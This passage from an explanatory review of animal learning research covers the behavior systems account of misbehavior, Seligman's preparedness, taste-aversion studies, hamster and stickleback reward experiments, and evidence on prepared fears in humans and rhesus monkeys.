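Timberlake had already tested substitution more directly in 1975 with his student Douglas Grant. As Arnet describes the experiment, they used a live rat on a platform to signal to another rat that food was coming. If simple substitution were correct, the second rat should have treated the first as food and tried to gnaw or bite it. Timberlake and Grant stood by, ready to intervene if that happened. Instead, the rats explored and sniffed the first rat, which is how rats normally behave toward one another when they are getting food.

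The substitution account explains the form of the behavior by the reward alone. Rats gnaw a lever that signals food, so on this account they should also have tried to gnaw another rat that signaled food. They did not, so the signal must also have influenced their behavior.

A defender of substitution could reply that an animal can treat a signal as food only as far as the signal allows, and that a live rat is hard to treat as a food pellet. But this doesn't explain why the rats made social contact instead of, say, waiting at the feeder. The incentive explanation does better because it predicts that the rats will approach the signal, although it doesn't predict that they will then behave socially.

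### From feeding to a bite

Timberlake and Grant concluded that training with food conditions a whole system of feeding behavior. The signal then brings out whichever parts of the system it supports. Timberlake developed this idea over the following decades, borrowing from ethologists, who had long described behavior as a hierarchy. His 1989 version had five levels, which can be illustrated by a hungry rat chasing a ball bearing that signals food:

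- The system serves one function, in this case feeding.
- The subsystem is one way to serve that function. Here it is predation, since a rat can hunt insects as well as gather food that stays still.
- The mode is a stage in the sequence. Timberlake's early version for the rat had three modes, which were searching for food, capturing it and handling it.
- The module connects a sensitivity to certain stimuli with a set of related movements. One such module makes the rat chase small moving objects.
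- The action is the movement itself, such as running, seizing or biting. Its exact form depends on the object.

Suppose the rat has learned that food follows the ball. The rolling ball is small and moving, so the rat chases and seizes it. The chase ends once the rat is holding the ball, but the rat can then turn it in its paws, carry it away or bite it. Each action changes what the rat sees and feels, which helps bring on the next. Nobody has to reward these movements separately, because they were already part of how rats feed.

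In this theory, learning modifies a system that the animal already has. Pairing the ball with food lets the ball set off a chase that a moving insect could also set off, rather than creating a chase out of random movements.

The theory could also explain why Boakes and colleagues' rats tended to deliver balls faster for water than for food. Water should engage drinking behavior, which gives a rat less reason to carry and bite things.

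In their last experiment, Timberlake and Lucas moved the feeder to the middle of the floor to try to bring out a more natural kind of feeding. Pigeons that feed on the ground often eat briefly in one place and then move away to look for more. Two of the four birds, all new to the experiments, circled the middle of the chamber with their heads toward the floor, much like pigeons looking for scattered grain. The other two directed much of their behavior at a wall, even though their food had only ever come from the floor. Timberlake and Lucas acknowledged that they did not yet know how this fit into the way pigeons naturally get food. The theory therefore explained the circling better than it explained the wall behavior, which was the most common behavior in their experiments.

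### Two replies from behavior analysis

Skinner did not dispute the Brelands' main finding, so the evidence against accidental reinforcement doesn't refute what he wrote about them. His book *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969) reprinted his 1966 essay on how evolution and individual experience both contribute to behavior. David Palmer, who wrote the foreword to a later edition, notes that Skinner accepted that evolved behavior can interfere with shaping. Skinner considered the Brelands' conclusions "plausible, and not disturbing".

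Skinner added that learned behavior can also interfere with inherited behavior, and he described behavior shaped in the laboratory that disrupted normal eating. He thought experiments should settle, case by case, what inheritance and learning each contribute. This position is reasonable and consistent with Marian's later statement that she and Keller had not rejected operant conditioning. However, a trainer cannot use it to predict whether the pig will carry the coin or root at it.

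William Baum, another behavior analyst, proposed that events that directly affect survival or reproduction "induce" activities related to them. A predator induces hiding, and prey induces hunting. The event does not have to come immediately before or after the activity. In this account, food induces natural feeding behavior, and when food depends on a trained response, it comes to induce that response too. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* (Novack, Schnell-Peskin and colleagues, 2023) uses this account to explain the raccoon's behavior.

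On this account, food would induce the raccoon both to put the coin in the box and to wash it. Because its time is limited, the longer it washes, the less it deposits. The washing needs no reward, accidental or deliberate, and can continue even when it delays the meal. But since food should induce both behaviors, the account needs something more to explain why washing increased while depositing decreased.

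### Predictions and results

The table compares the predictions of the five explanations with what researchers have observed. Some of the predictions are inferences, because proponents did not always apply their explanation to every question.

| Explanation | Form of the behavior | Must the signal predict food? | If the behavior earns nothing or costs food | If the animal is hungrier | Can it start late? |
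|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement | Arbitrary, and different in each animal | No | It fades | No clear prediction | Yes, by chance |
| Overpowering instinct | The species' natural food-getting | Not specified | It continues | It gets stronger | Yes |
| Stimulus substitution | The same as the response to the reward | Yes | It continues while the signal predicts food | It gets stronger | Not without a further cause |
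| Incentive | Approach and contact | Yes | It continues while the signal is attractive | It gets stronger | Not without a further cause |
| Behavior system | Depends on the reward and the signal | Usually | It continues or gives way to other feeding behavior | It usually gets stronger | Yes, but the timing is not specified |
| Observed | Typical of the species, and varies with the reward and signal | Usually, but not for every species and object | It often continues, but some animals mostly stop | The evidence conflicts | Sometimes |

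The form of the behavior is the best evidence for choosing between the explanations. Accidental reinforcement cannot be the main cause, because animals of the same species tend to develop similar behavior that resembles how they naturally get food. It may still contribute to differences between individuals. Timberlake and Lucas's birds, for example, all had the same general routine but varied in how much they scratched or swung their necks.

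The strict version of substitution is also wrong, because rats do not try to eat another rat that signals food. A looser version, in which the animal's response depends on what the signal allows, fits this result but is hard to distinguish from the behavior-system explanation.

The Brelands' explanation correctly predicted the form and persistence of the behavior in their main cases. But it doesn't explain why a lit key attracts a pigeon only after the pigeon has learned that it predicts food. The behavior system explanation keeps the Brelands' idea that feeding behavior is inherited and adds Pavlovian learning to explain which objects trigger it.

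Evidence about hunger does little to distinguish between the explanations. Most of them imply that a hungrier animal should show more of the behavior. The results from the Brelands' pigs and Boakes and colleagues' rats conflict, and they are too weak to count against any of the explanations.

None of the five explanations predicts how long a pig should carry coins efficiently before it begins to root. The Brelands expected a gradual decline but did not say what controls its speed. In the pigeon experiments, feeding movements took anywhere from one session to several weeks to appear. A theory of drift should explain both that range and the pigs' delay.

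The remaining explanations are partly compatible. The incentive explanation mainly explains how strongly a signal attracts an animal, while the behavior system explanation mainly explains what the animal does with it. Differences in attraction could explain why one rat goes to the lever and another to the food cup, though both have inherited much the same feeding system. That feeding system could explain why a rat gnaws the signal when it is a lever but sniffs it when it is another rat.

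Baum's account and Timberlake's behavior system account explain misbehavior in mostly the same way, with different wording. In both, food brings out an evolved group of activities, some of which compete with the trained one. Timberlake's account describes the order and organization of those activities in more detail, while Baum's focuses more on how the animal divides its time.

### Whether behavior systems predict enough

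The main complaint about the behavior systems approach is that it seldom yields exact predictions. Michael Domjan, a psychologist who has used it extensively, told Arnet that in practice it works more as a guide to where to look than as a theory that derives clear predictions from general laws. Rats and pigeons both have feeding systems, but the parts of those systems differ, so researchers have to study each species before they can predict much about it.

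Domjan also pointed out that the approach is most useful for cases that fall between operant conditioning, Pavlovian conditioning and ecology, such as misbehavior. Researchers in only one of these areas could ignore such cases and keep their theories.

The ball-bearing experiments show why the complaint matters. Timberlake's handling mode includes rejecting food as well as eating and hoarding it, so a researcher can attribute a rat's chewing the ball to the modules for eating and its dropping the ball at once to the module for rejection. When other rodents did not touch the ball more after it came to predict food, Timberlake and Washburne suspected that the size and timing of the balls were responsible, and kept the theory.

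Timberlake had made a similar criticism at a 1988 symposium on Skinner's work. He argued that Skinner had made his terms precise by defining them rather than testing them against nature. Arnet summarizes the result as a framework that gave researchers names for their observations, but not necessarily anything more. A list of feeding modules can have the same weakness if researchers choose the module after seeing the behavior.

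The approach has still been productive as a guide. Timberlake's ideas about natural foraging led him to examine the straight alley itself, and he found that rats learn to run down it even without food at the end. He attributed this to their tendency to follow trails and edges, whereas psychologists had long assumed that rats learned to run because they found food. He also argued that laboratory equipment had hidden the importance of species differences because its designers had already fitted it to the animals, for example by not requiring rats to peck keys.

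The theory's predictions are strongest when researchers make them before seeing the result. Timberlake and Grant expected their rats to sniff the live signal, while substitution predicted that they would bite it. Researchers could test the Brelands' cases the same way by recording how raccoons handle crayfish, fruit and eggs. Then, before giving a raccoon a coin, a soft ball or a smooth stone as a signal for food, they could write down what it should do with each.

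## Which associations animals learn easily

A trainer needs to know which signals and actions a raccoon will readily connect with a reward, as well as what it does with its food. In his 1970 article against general-process learning theory, Martin Seligman introduced the idea of preparedness to explain why animals learn some associations more easily than others. Preparedness is how readily a species can learn a particular association because of its evolutionary history.

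### From prepared to contraprepared

Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled eating filet mignon with sauce béarnaise in 1966 and starting to vomit about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him from then on, but he developed no aversion to the steak or the plate. Learning that stomach flu was going around did not help, and he still had the aversion 13 years later. If this was Pavlovian conditioning, it was unusual, because laboratory signals had to come much closer to the outcome and because the steak had also preceded the illness without becoming aversive.

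Seligman ranked associations by how much training an animal needs to learn them. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* divides the scale into three regions:

- Prepared associations may take only one trial.
- Unprepared associations take repeated pairings.
- Contraprepared associations go against the species' makeup, and the animal learns them very slowly or not at all.

*Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, a Spanish translation of the 1970 article, describes pigeons as prepared to peck a key that predicts grain, cats as contraprepared to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs as contraprepared to yawn for food. Dogs also have trouble using a signal's location to decide whether to respond, or its type to decide which way to go. Seligman included human language on the scale of preparedness, and he speculated that the laws of learning might differ between prepared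 and contraprepared associations.

The scale measures how quickly an animal learns a behavior, but not how long the animal keeps doing it. The Brelands' pigs soon learned to carry coins to the bank for food, so this behavior can't have been contraprepared for them, yet their performance later collapsed. Preparedness could still help explain the collapse if pigs also readily learn to treat a small object as a signal for food. But then two associations are involved, and knowing how easily a pig learns each one isn't enough to predict which will control its behavior after several months.

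### Taste with illness, light with shock

The best evidence for preparedness came from research on radiation. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes how the psychologist John Garcia looked for effects of low doses on rats and found little, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber. Their water came from plastic bottles there and from glass ones in their home cages, so Garcia suspected that the plastic slightly changed its taste. When he and his colleagues flavored the chamber water with saccharin, the rats drank far less of it.

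In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) then tested whether the type of signal mattered. Whenever a rat licked a spout, it tasted saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Some rats became ill afterward, from radiation or a lithium injection, and others received a foot shock. After several trials, the experimenters tested each rat with the taste alone and with the light and noise alone.

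| Signal | Aversion after illness | Aversion after shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of saccharin | Much stronger | Weaker |
| Light and noise | Weaker | Much stronger |

The stronger signal changes with the outcome, so neither a general tendency to notice tastes more than lights and noises nor a greater power of illness over shock as a punishment explains the whole table. The first could account for the illness column alone, and the second for the taste row alone.

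Suppose the strength of an aversion were just the strength of the signal multiplied by the strength of the outcome. If taste has a strength of 3, light and noise 1, illness 2 and shock 1, then taste produces the stronger aversion after both illness (6 versus 2) and shock (3 versus 1). No positive numbers can make taste produce the stronger aversion after illness and the weaker one after shock, so the result must depend on how each signal combines with each outcome.

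People usually cite the experiment as evidence that taste has a special connection with illness. Domjan points out that it is equally strong evidence that sights and sounds have a special connection with pain.

Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968), in *Cues*, found the same pattern with food pellets that differed in either flavor or size. Rats ate less when the experimenters paired flavor with illness or size with shock, but not when they swapped the pairings. Domjan considers this experiment less well controlled, because a rat had to bite a pellet to taste it but could see its size without doing anything.

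Traditional learning theorists were hard to convince. In *Tilting at the paper mills of Academe*, Garcia (1981) wrote that his group had published about 20 papers on radiation without a rejection before he turned to learning theory. A prestigious journal then rejected the 1966 paper. Seligman recalled that one leading theorist thought Garcia's findings were no more likely than "bird droppings in a cuckoo clock".

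### What the missing control groups might have shown

Some of the criticism was reasonable. Garcia and Koelling had no control groups, so they could not show how rats would have responded to the signals if no illness or shock had followed. In 1976, Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested that illness might temporarily make rats wary of any new taste, and shock of any new light or noise. Rats could then produce the pattern in the table without having associated any of the signals with illness or shock.

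Domjan and Van Miller found such temporary effects. Rats that had just received a shock avoided whichever of two signals, a light or a noise, was new to them. They did not avoid it if the shock had come five minutes earlier. Rats drank less of a new saccharin solution 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not 6 hours after one.

Miller and Domjan gave every conditioned rat both illness and shock, a day apart. For each rat, only one of the two followed a signal, which was either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. Other rats got a harmless injection of salt water instead. Each rat had a single conditioning trial and was tested five days later, long after any temporary wariness should have passed. The rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. The experimenters saw no sign of learning when light came before illness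 or taste came before shock.

Miller also showed the effect without measuring how much rats drank. He put saccharin directly into their mouths through a tube and played a noise regardless of what they did. Rats that had learned about shock froze when they heard the noise, and rats that had learned about illness gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads when they tasted the saccharin.

A further objection was that adult rats might have learned from ordinary life that tastes, rather than sights, come before changes in the stomach. Domjan's group answered it by testing pups five days old, and later one day old. Pups this young cannot yet see or hear, so the experimenters used the feel of a cardboard floor instead of a light and noise. Illness made the pups avoid only the taste, and shock made them avoid only the cardboard. One-day-old pups have had very little time outside the womb to learn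 such a rule, so the bias is probably largely inherited.

This evidence is good, but it comes from fewer people than its fame suggests. By 2015 researchers had published about 3,000 reports on taste aversion. Domjan estimated that fewer than a dozen of them included all four combinations of signal and outcome, and five of those came from his own group.

### Learning over hours

Animals can also learn taste aversions over unusually long delays. Pavlov's dogs could learn when the outcome came a minute or more after the signal, but rats can learn to avoid a taste when illness follows 4 to 6 hours later. Domjan writes that nobody has found learning over such delays in other situations. The ability is useful to an animal that eats many things because poison can take hours to act.

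Ouellette (1976) describes one experiment that found significant aversions in rats injected 30, 75 or 120 minutes after drinking. But in another, the aversion weakened as the delay increased from about half an hour to 24 hours.

Selectivity alone does not enable rats to connect a taste with an illness that comes hours later. One theory held that it did, because the things a rat sees and hears between a meal and an illness cannot compete with the taste of the meal if the rat does not readily connect them with feeling sick. But newborn pups connected taste with illness selectively, and they did so only when the injection that made them ill came immediately after the taste, not 30 or 90 minutes later. Domjan's group found that the ability to learn over long delays developed with age at about the same rate as other forms of working memory.

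The pups also complicate Seligman's scale, which ranks associations from prepared to contraprepared. They learned to connect taste with illness more easily than touch with illness, so the association was prepared in one respect, but they could not yet learn it when the illness came after a delay. A single ranking does not distinguish between these two abilities.

### Birds that avoid a color

If evolution has fitted learning to how a species finds food, birds that choose food by sight should connect illness with how food looks. In 1971, experimenters gave bobwhite quail water that was sour or dyed a dark color, then used a drug to make the birds ill half an hour later. The quail learned in one trial to avoid the sour water, as rats do. Unlike rats, they also learned to avoid water that differed only in color, and color affected them more than taste did.

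Chicks relied on color even more. Gaston (1980) made chicks ill after they drank colored sucrose solution, and they learned to avoid it by its color. When the solution had no color and taste was its only new feature, the chicks did not learn to avoid it.

These results show that the best signal for illness differs between species. However, the experiments lacked a part of the Garcia and Koelling design, a group of birds that received a shock instead of the drug. They therefore can't show whether quail and chicks connect color with illness in particular or whether color is a stronger signal for them in general.

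Rats also pay some attention to the look of food. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that after illness rats developed stronger aversions to the appearance of the food itself than to the appearance of the food bin or the chamber. An experimenter who uses a light in the chamber as the visual signal may therefore underestimate what rats can learn by sight. But the signal's location can't fully explain the difference between rats and quail, because in the quail experiment the dye was in the water.

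### Hamsters that would not wash for food

Seligman's scale also covers actions, which matter more to a trainer. In 1975, Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, gave hungry golden hamsters food for doing things that hamsters do naturally, rewarding each hamster for a different kind of action. Digging, rearing up on the hind legs and "scrabbling" (standing upright and scraping at a wall with the forepaws) increased sharply, but face washing, scratching with a hind leg and scent marking barely changed.

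The effect of hunger on each action predicted this result. Hungry hamsters did more of the actions that food later increased, even without a reward, and they washed less. Digging, rearing and scrabbling therefore seem to be part of a hamster's search for food, while washing seems to be something it does when it has no urgent need to eat. On this view, a trainer could find out which actions to reward by watching what the animal does when it gets hungry.

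Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, tested this explanation more stringently. She used hamsters that were not hungry, kept them in their home cages, and rewarded them with either sunflower seeds to hoard or strips of paper for their nests. For each type of reward, four hamsters had to rear to earn it, four had to scrabble and four had to wash. If reward had failed to increase washing before because hunger and unfamiliar surroundings suppressed it, reward should have worked better under these conditions.

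Hamsters that reared or scrabbled for seeds routinely collected 90 to 100 or more in a 20-minute session, but rewarding washing with seeds increased it only slightly and slowly. Paper had even less effect on washing. Hamsters that had to wash for paper collected fewer than five strips per session on average, though they had taken 20 to 30 when the strips were free. Shettleworth then sprayed five other hamsters with a fine mist of water, which made them wash much more, but rewarding washing with paper did not increase it further.

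The pattern was the same in well-fed hamsters working for nest material, so hunger and an interest in feeding cannot fully explain it. Perhaps many rewards can increase rearing and scrabbling because these are general ways of looking for things. Washing may also be partly involuntary, but consequences did affect it in other experiments, where punishment affected washing and scrabbling more than rearing.

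Shettleworth's records suggest that the hamsters working for seeds had learned that washing brought food. At first they were slow to stop washing and collect a seed, which delayed the reward and may have slowed their learning. Later they stood near the feeder and made a series of very short washing movements, many lasting less than a second. Shettleworth proposed that starting to wash made the hamster expect food, and that this expectation interrupted the washing. These hamsters seemed to learn what earned a seed but could not keep doing it. This makes them more like the Brelands' pigs than like the rats in the Garcia and Koelling experiment, which did not seem to learn that a taste predicted shock.

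### Cats that licked and fish that bit

Thorndike had seen something similar in his cats. In his usual experiments, as Staddon describes them, a cat shut in a box pawed at the door, scratched the walls, mewed and rubbed against things until one of these opened the latch. In other tests Thorndike opened the door himself when the cat licked or scratched itself. Unlike pawing and clawing, grooming is not a way of getting out of a box. The cats found this harder to learn, and the lick often shrank to a faint, hurried movement, much like the hamsters' washing.

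The ethologist Piet Sevenster found a comparable mismatch in male sticklebacks. He rewarded them with the sight of either a rival male, which they tried to fight, or a female, which they courted. The fish would swim through a ring for either reward. They readily bit a rod to see a rival, but bit it much less often to see a female. Biting is part of fighting, and a male that expects a female begins to court, which interferes with biting.

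Sevenster's results are better evidence than Shettleworth's for a special match between action and reward. Sevenster's fish bit readily for a rival male and swam through a ring to see a female, so their reluctance to bite for a female can't be explained by biting being hard to reward in general or by the female being a weak reward. Shettleworth's hamsters washed little for food, seeds or paper, so washing may be hard to increase with any reward. To show that washing is contraprepared for food in particular, an experimenter would need to find a reward that does make hamsters wash more.

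### Whether preparedness explains anything

Critics have called preparedness circular. Seligman defined it by how easily an animal learns an association, so it can't explain why rats quickly learn to connect taste with illness. The modelers had a similar problem when they chose the strength of a pigeon's Pavlovian bias after seeing how often it pecked. Seligman admitted in 1980 that people had found his claim "a bit ill-defined". The problem is especially serious for human phobias, because psychologists can easily invent an evolutionary reason for a fear they already know is common.

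Researchers can avoid this circularity by predicting ease of learning from something other than how easily the animal learns. One option is how the species feeds, which correctly predicts that quail will use color. Similarly, according to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know at birth, foraging birds learn more readily to leave a place where they have just found food than to return to it, which makes sense if they have eaten everything there. Shettleworth's measure of how hunger changes each action was also independent of training. It gave her a prediction that could fail, and her later experiments showed that it was incomplete.

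These arguments depend on a guess about the past, because nobody recorded how often tastes or colors signaled poison to the ancestors of rats and quail. Aimee Dunlap, a biologist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL), and her colleague Stephens avoided guessing by creating the evolutionary history themselves. Their mathematical model predicts that animals will evolve to learn best about whichever signals have been most reliable (UMSL, 2014).

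Suppose an odor correctly identifies food containing quinine, a bitter chemical that fruit flies avoid, 90% of the time, while a color does so only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Flies that learn to go by the odor will choose correctly more often than flies that go by the color. If flies that choose correctly leave more offspring, later generations should become better at learning about odors, or about colors if color is the reliable signal instead.

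Dunlap and Stephens set up both kinds of world for separate populations of fruit flies. They controlled how reliably odor or color predicted quinine, let the flies evolve for 40 generations and then tested their learning. As the model had predicted, some populations had evolved to learn better about odor and others about color.

This is the best answer to the charge of circularity, because Dunlap and Stephens decided how reliable each signal would be before they measured how well the flies learned about it. The flies could have failed to change or changed in the wrong direction. The opposite results in the two worlds also rule out the simpler explanation that selection had made the flies better learners overall. Selection can improve learning more generally, however. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies for 51 generations under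 conditions that favored flies that could remember for several hours which egg-laying surface had contained quinine, and the flies' ability to learn improved.

The fly experiment shows that reliable signals can produce a learning bias, but not that they produced the one in rats. It varied only the signals and didn't select flies according to which actions had brought food, so it provides no direct evidence about why hamsters dig for a reward but don't wash for it, or why a raccoon rubs its coins.

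Dunlap's laboratory kept some of the populations for follow-up studies of the costs of learning, the mechanisms of memory, and differences in genes and gene activity. According to the laboratory's page, *experimental evolution of cognition* (Cognition on the Wing), the flies died out during the pandemic shutdown, and the researchers are now working through the data they had already collected.

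## Prepared fears in humans and monkeys

In 1971 Seligman applied his idea of preparedness to human phobias. He argued that people readily fear snakes, spiders and heights because ancestors who quickly learned to fear such dangers were more likely to survive. Guns and electrical outlets can also kill, but they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people to fear them.

*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) describes three surveys covering 206 cases of phobia in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland. Raters judged that most patients feared something that had probably been dangerous before modern technology. This fits Seligman's argument, but people also grow up hearing frightening stories about snakes, so the surveys cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of culture.

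Psychologists often merge three claims about these fears:

- People learn to fear ancestral threats faster than other things.
- Once they have learned such a fear, they lose it more slowly.
- Ancestral threats attract more attention or cause more fear before any learning.

*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, a 2019 clinical review, states the first two claims in a single sentence, but an experiment can support one claim without supporting the others.

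### Pictures and mild shocks

The psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues began testing these claims on volunteers in the 1970s. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. It responds to attention and general arousal as well as to fear.

In a 1975 experiment, participants saw a picture for 8 seconds and received an uncomfortable but not painful shock as it ended. Comparison groups received the shocks and pictures at separate times or saw only the pictures. The experimenters then showed the picture 10 times without shock. One pairing of a snake picture with shock was enough to keep responses higher than in the comparison groups. With pictures unrelated to fear, such as houses, even five pairings had no lasting effect.

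From 1976 the researchers usually showed each person two pictures of the same kind. A shock might follow a snake but never a spider, or a flower but never a mushroom. They subtracted the response to the safe picture from the response to the picture paired with shock, then compared this difference between animals and plants. If shocks made people react more strongly to both animals, the subtraction should remove that effect.

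People learned to associate animals and plants with shock at about the same rate, but their responses to the animals lasted longer during extinction. Perhaps people learned both associations too quickly for a difference in speed to show.

Only a few experiments compared ancestral threats with modern ones. In 1981, Hugdahl and Kärker found that conditioned responses to snakes and spiders extinguished more slowly than those to electrical outlets, and another laboratory found slower extinction for snakes than for guns. But in 1989 Hugdahl and Johnsen found that a gun pointed at the viewer and followed by a loud noise worked about as well as a snake facing the viewer and followed by a shock. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) cite this result as evidence against any special advantage for ancestral threats.

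Öhman and Mineka replied that people had responded strongly to the pointed guns before any noise. People also responded more to a pointed gun when the noise followed a gun aimed to the side. So the pointed guns may have alarmed people without them learning much about the noise. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves only two experiments of this kind in favor of an ancestral advantage.

### A small effect that often fails to replicate

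In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of extinction with pictures of snakes and spiders. Only 10 of the 27 tests significantly supported preparedness. They suspected that journals had favored positive results in the early years.

Counting significant results can mislead when experiments are too small to detect a real effect reliably. *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, by Del Giudice, therefore reanalyzed the tests. He reclassified one as positive and excluded another as uninformative, which left 11 significant results out of 26. All eight usable tests from 1975 to 1981 were significant, but three of the 18 published from 1986 onward were.

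Del Giudice then looked at how small the significant p-values were. If there were no real effect and researchers had published only their lucky results, p-values between 0 and 0.05 would be about equally common. He found more very small values than that, which suggests that some of the effect is real. However, when he excluded the studies by Öhman's group, he estimated that the effect accounts for only about 1% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

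The difference was small in a 1986 analysis by E. W. Cook, Hodes and Lang. When participants felt the unpleasant event on their skin, they responded during extinction to 43% of the snake and spider pictures that had been paired with it and 36% of those that had not. For pictures unrelated to fear, the figures were 27% and 25%. Preparedness predicts a larger gap for snakes and spiders, and the observed gaps were 7 points and 2 points. Only the first was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the two gaps differed. In the direct test across all six experiments, with 292 people, the difference was not significant.

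Del Giudice estimated that an experiment would need roughly 100 to 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect, but the median experiment had 54. He called for large preregistered tests, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting the data.

### Monkeys that watched edited films

Experiments with people are also limited because researchers can ethically give only mild shocks, which don't produce anything like a phobia, and because nearly everyone already has some opinion of snakes. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka avoided both problems by using rhesus monkeys that had been raised in a Wisconsin laboratory and had never seen a snake or a flower.

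Monkeys from the wild are often terrified of snakes. Laboratory-reared monkeys usually are not, but they can learn this fear by watching a frightened monkey. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether laboratory-reared monkeys could learn to fear flowers in the same way. The researchers filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a large toy snake, then edited the film to replace those snakes with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. The observer monkeys therefore saw the same frightened behavior whichever version they watched.

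The 22 observer monkeys in the first experiment watched the films over 12 sessions. To test them, the experimenters put a toy snake or flowers in an open box and a treat on the far side, so that the monkey had to reach over the object. They timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and recorded signs of fear such as grimacing, clutching the cage or retreating to the back.

Before the films, the monkeys reached over toy snakes and flowers as readily as over wood blocks. The table shows the results of this experiment, an earlier one with more complicated films, and a later one with 20 monkeys.

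| Object the filmed monkey feared | Objects it treated calmly | What the observers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Toy snake | Wood blocks | Fear of toy snakes |
| Flowers | Wood blocks | No significant fear of flowers |
| Toy snake | Flowers and wood blocks | Most came to fear toy snakes but not flowers |
| Flowers | Toy snake and wood blocks | Few showed fear of flowers; 2 of 13 came to fear toy snakes |
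| Toy crocodile | Toy rabbit and wood blocks | Fear of the toy crocodile |
| Toy rabbit | Toy crocodile and wood blocks | No significant fear of the toy rabbit |

In another experiment, monkeys learned that the flowers signaled food as readily as they learned that the toy snakes did, so the flowers were not simply hard to notice or learn about. As in Garcia and Koelling's experiment with taste and shock, learning depended on the combination of signal and outcome.

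The psychologist Graham Davey objected that the filmed monkeys had been reacting to a snake. Some monkeys respond differently to different predators, so the monkeys watching the film might have recognized a reaction that made sense for a snake but not for a flower. Öhman and Mineka replied that nobody had found such predator-specific signals in rhesus monkeys. Filming monkeys frightened by something other than a snake would test the objection directly. The experiments also used only two kinds of threatening object, both reptiles.

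### The proposed fear module

Öhman and Mineka used this evidence to argue that mammals have a fear module, a partly independent system that evolved to deal with danger. They gave it four properties:

- **Selectivity:** it responds to ancestral threats, and learns about them, more readily than other things.
- **Automaticity:** it can start a fear response before the person consciously recognizes the threat.
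- **Encapsulation:** once it is active, conscious thought has little influence on it.
- **A specialized neural circuit:** it depends on a network centered on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe.

They compared their reasoning to a medical diagnosis, in which no single sign is enough but several together can be convincing.

To test whether conditioned fear responses are automatic, Öhman and Soares showed people a picture for 30 milliseconds and immediately covered it with a scrambled one. People could only guess what they had seen. They still showed conditioned responses to snakes and spiders, but not to flowers and mushrooms. However, Flykt reported in 1999 that people also responded to pointed guns under these conditions, so the effect may not be limited to ancestral threats.

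The evidence for encapsulation came from experiments in which researchers told people that there would be no more shocks. In 1977 Hugdahl and Öhman reported that this immediately ended conditioned responses to circles and triangles but had no effect on responses to threatening pictures. Öhman's laboratory obtained a similar result in 1993. But Del Giudice notes that the 1977 paper did not directly test whether extinction differed between the two kinds of picture, because the data did not meet the test's assumptions. Encapsulation is also in doubt because more recent experiments, including one by Luck and colleagues in 2020, have found that instructions can remove conditioned fear of threatening faces and animals.

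There is good evidence that the amygdala is important for fear, but this does little to show that the fear module is selective, because the same circuit could support a learned fear of guns as well as one of snakes.

### Expectation, sensitization and familiarity

Davey attributed the results to participants' expectations. People tend to expect a shock after a snake even before the experiment begins, and the stronger that expectation is, the more trials without shock they may need to give it up. In a 1986 experiment by Dawson and colleagues, people showed conditioned skin responses only after they had worked out which picture predicted shock, and the responses faded as their expectations did.

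But initial expectations don't explain everything. Tomarken and colleagues showed participants 72 slides of flowers, mushrooms, and either snakes or spiders, with a shock equally likely after each kind. People who already feared the animals greatly overestimated how often shocks followed them. In later experiments, people initially expected shocks after both threatening animals and damaged electrical outlets. After receiving random shocks, they overestimated the connection only for the animals.

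Another possibility is sensitization, a temporary increase in responsiveness caused by the shock. Öhman's group had found that the threat of shock made people respond more to pictures of snakes. Sensitization can't explain the whole 1975 result, because people who received the shock and the snake picture separately did not keep responding as strongly as those who received them together.

Lovibond and colleagues proposed a subtler version in 1993. If people learn that one of two snake pictures is safe, that knowledge might prevent sensitization to it, so the subtraction would not remove the effect. In the 1986 analysis, however, people responded to 36% of the safe animals but only 25% of the safe pictures unrelated to fear, so learning that the animals were safe does not seem to have prevented much sensitization.

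Familiarity could also matter. People have seen many harmless flowers, which should make it harder to learn that a flower predicts shock. Familiarity can't explain the monkey results, because the monkeys had never seen flowers or snakes before the experiments.

Attention is hard to separate from preparedness. In search tasks, people find a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. If a picture attracts attention, a person may learn more about what follows it. Öhman and Mineka suggested that evolution could have produced the learning bias by making snakes attract more attention.

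### How well each claim is supported

*Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (Stussi, 2025) tested the first two claims together by pooling four earlier experiments with 247 participants. Each person saw threatening, pleasant and neutral pictures. The threatening pictures were angry faces in three experiments and snakes in the fourth. The pleasant ones were babies, happy faces or erotic images.

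Conditioned responses lasted equally long for threatening and pleasant pictures, and longer for both than for neutral ones. The best-fitting model used one learning rate for unexpected shocks and another for expected shocks that didn't come. The second rate, η, is the fraction by which each trial without shock lowers the expectation of shock, *V*. If *V* is 0.8 when the shocks stop, it falls to about 0.09 after six trials with η = 0.3, but only to about 0.43 with η = 0.1. Stussi found a lower η for both threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones.

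Slower extinction is therefore the best-supported claim about people, but the effect is small and may come from how much a picture matters to the viewer rather than from danger. The pooled analysis reused data from the original experiments, so it is not an independent replication. It also left out 65 of the 312 people recruited, including 26 who had not shown conditioning. The monkey experiments can't show whether fear of snakes extinguishes more slowly than fear of flowers, because the monkeys did not learn to fear flowers.

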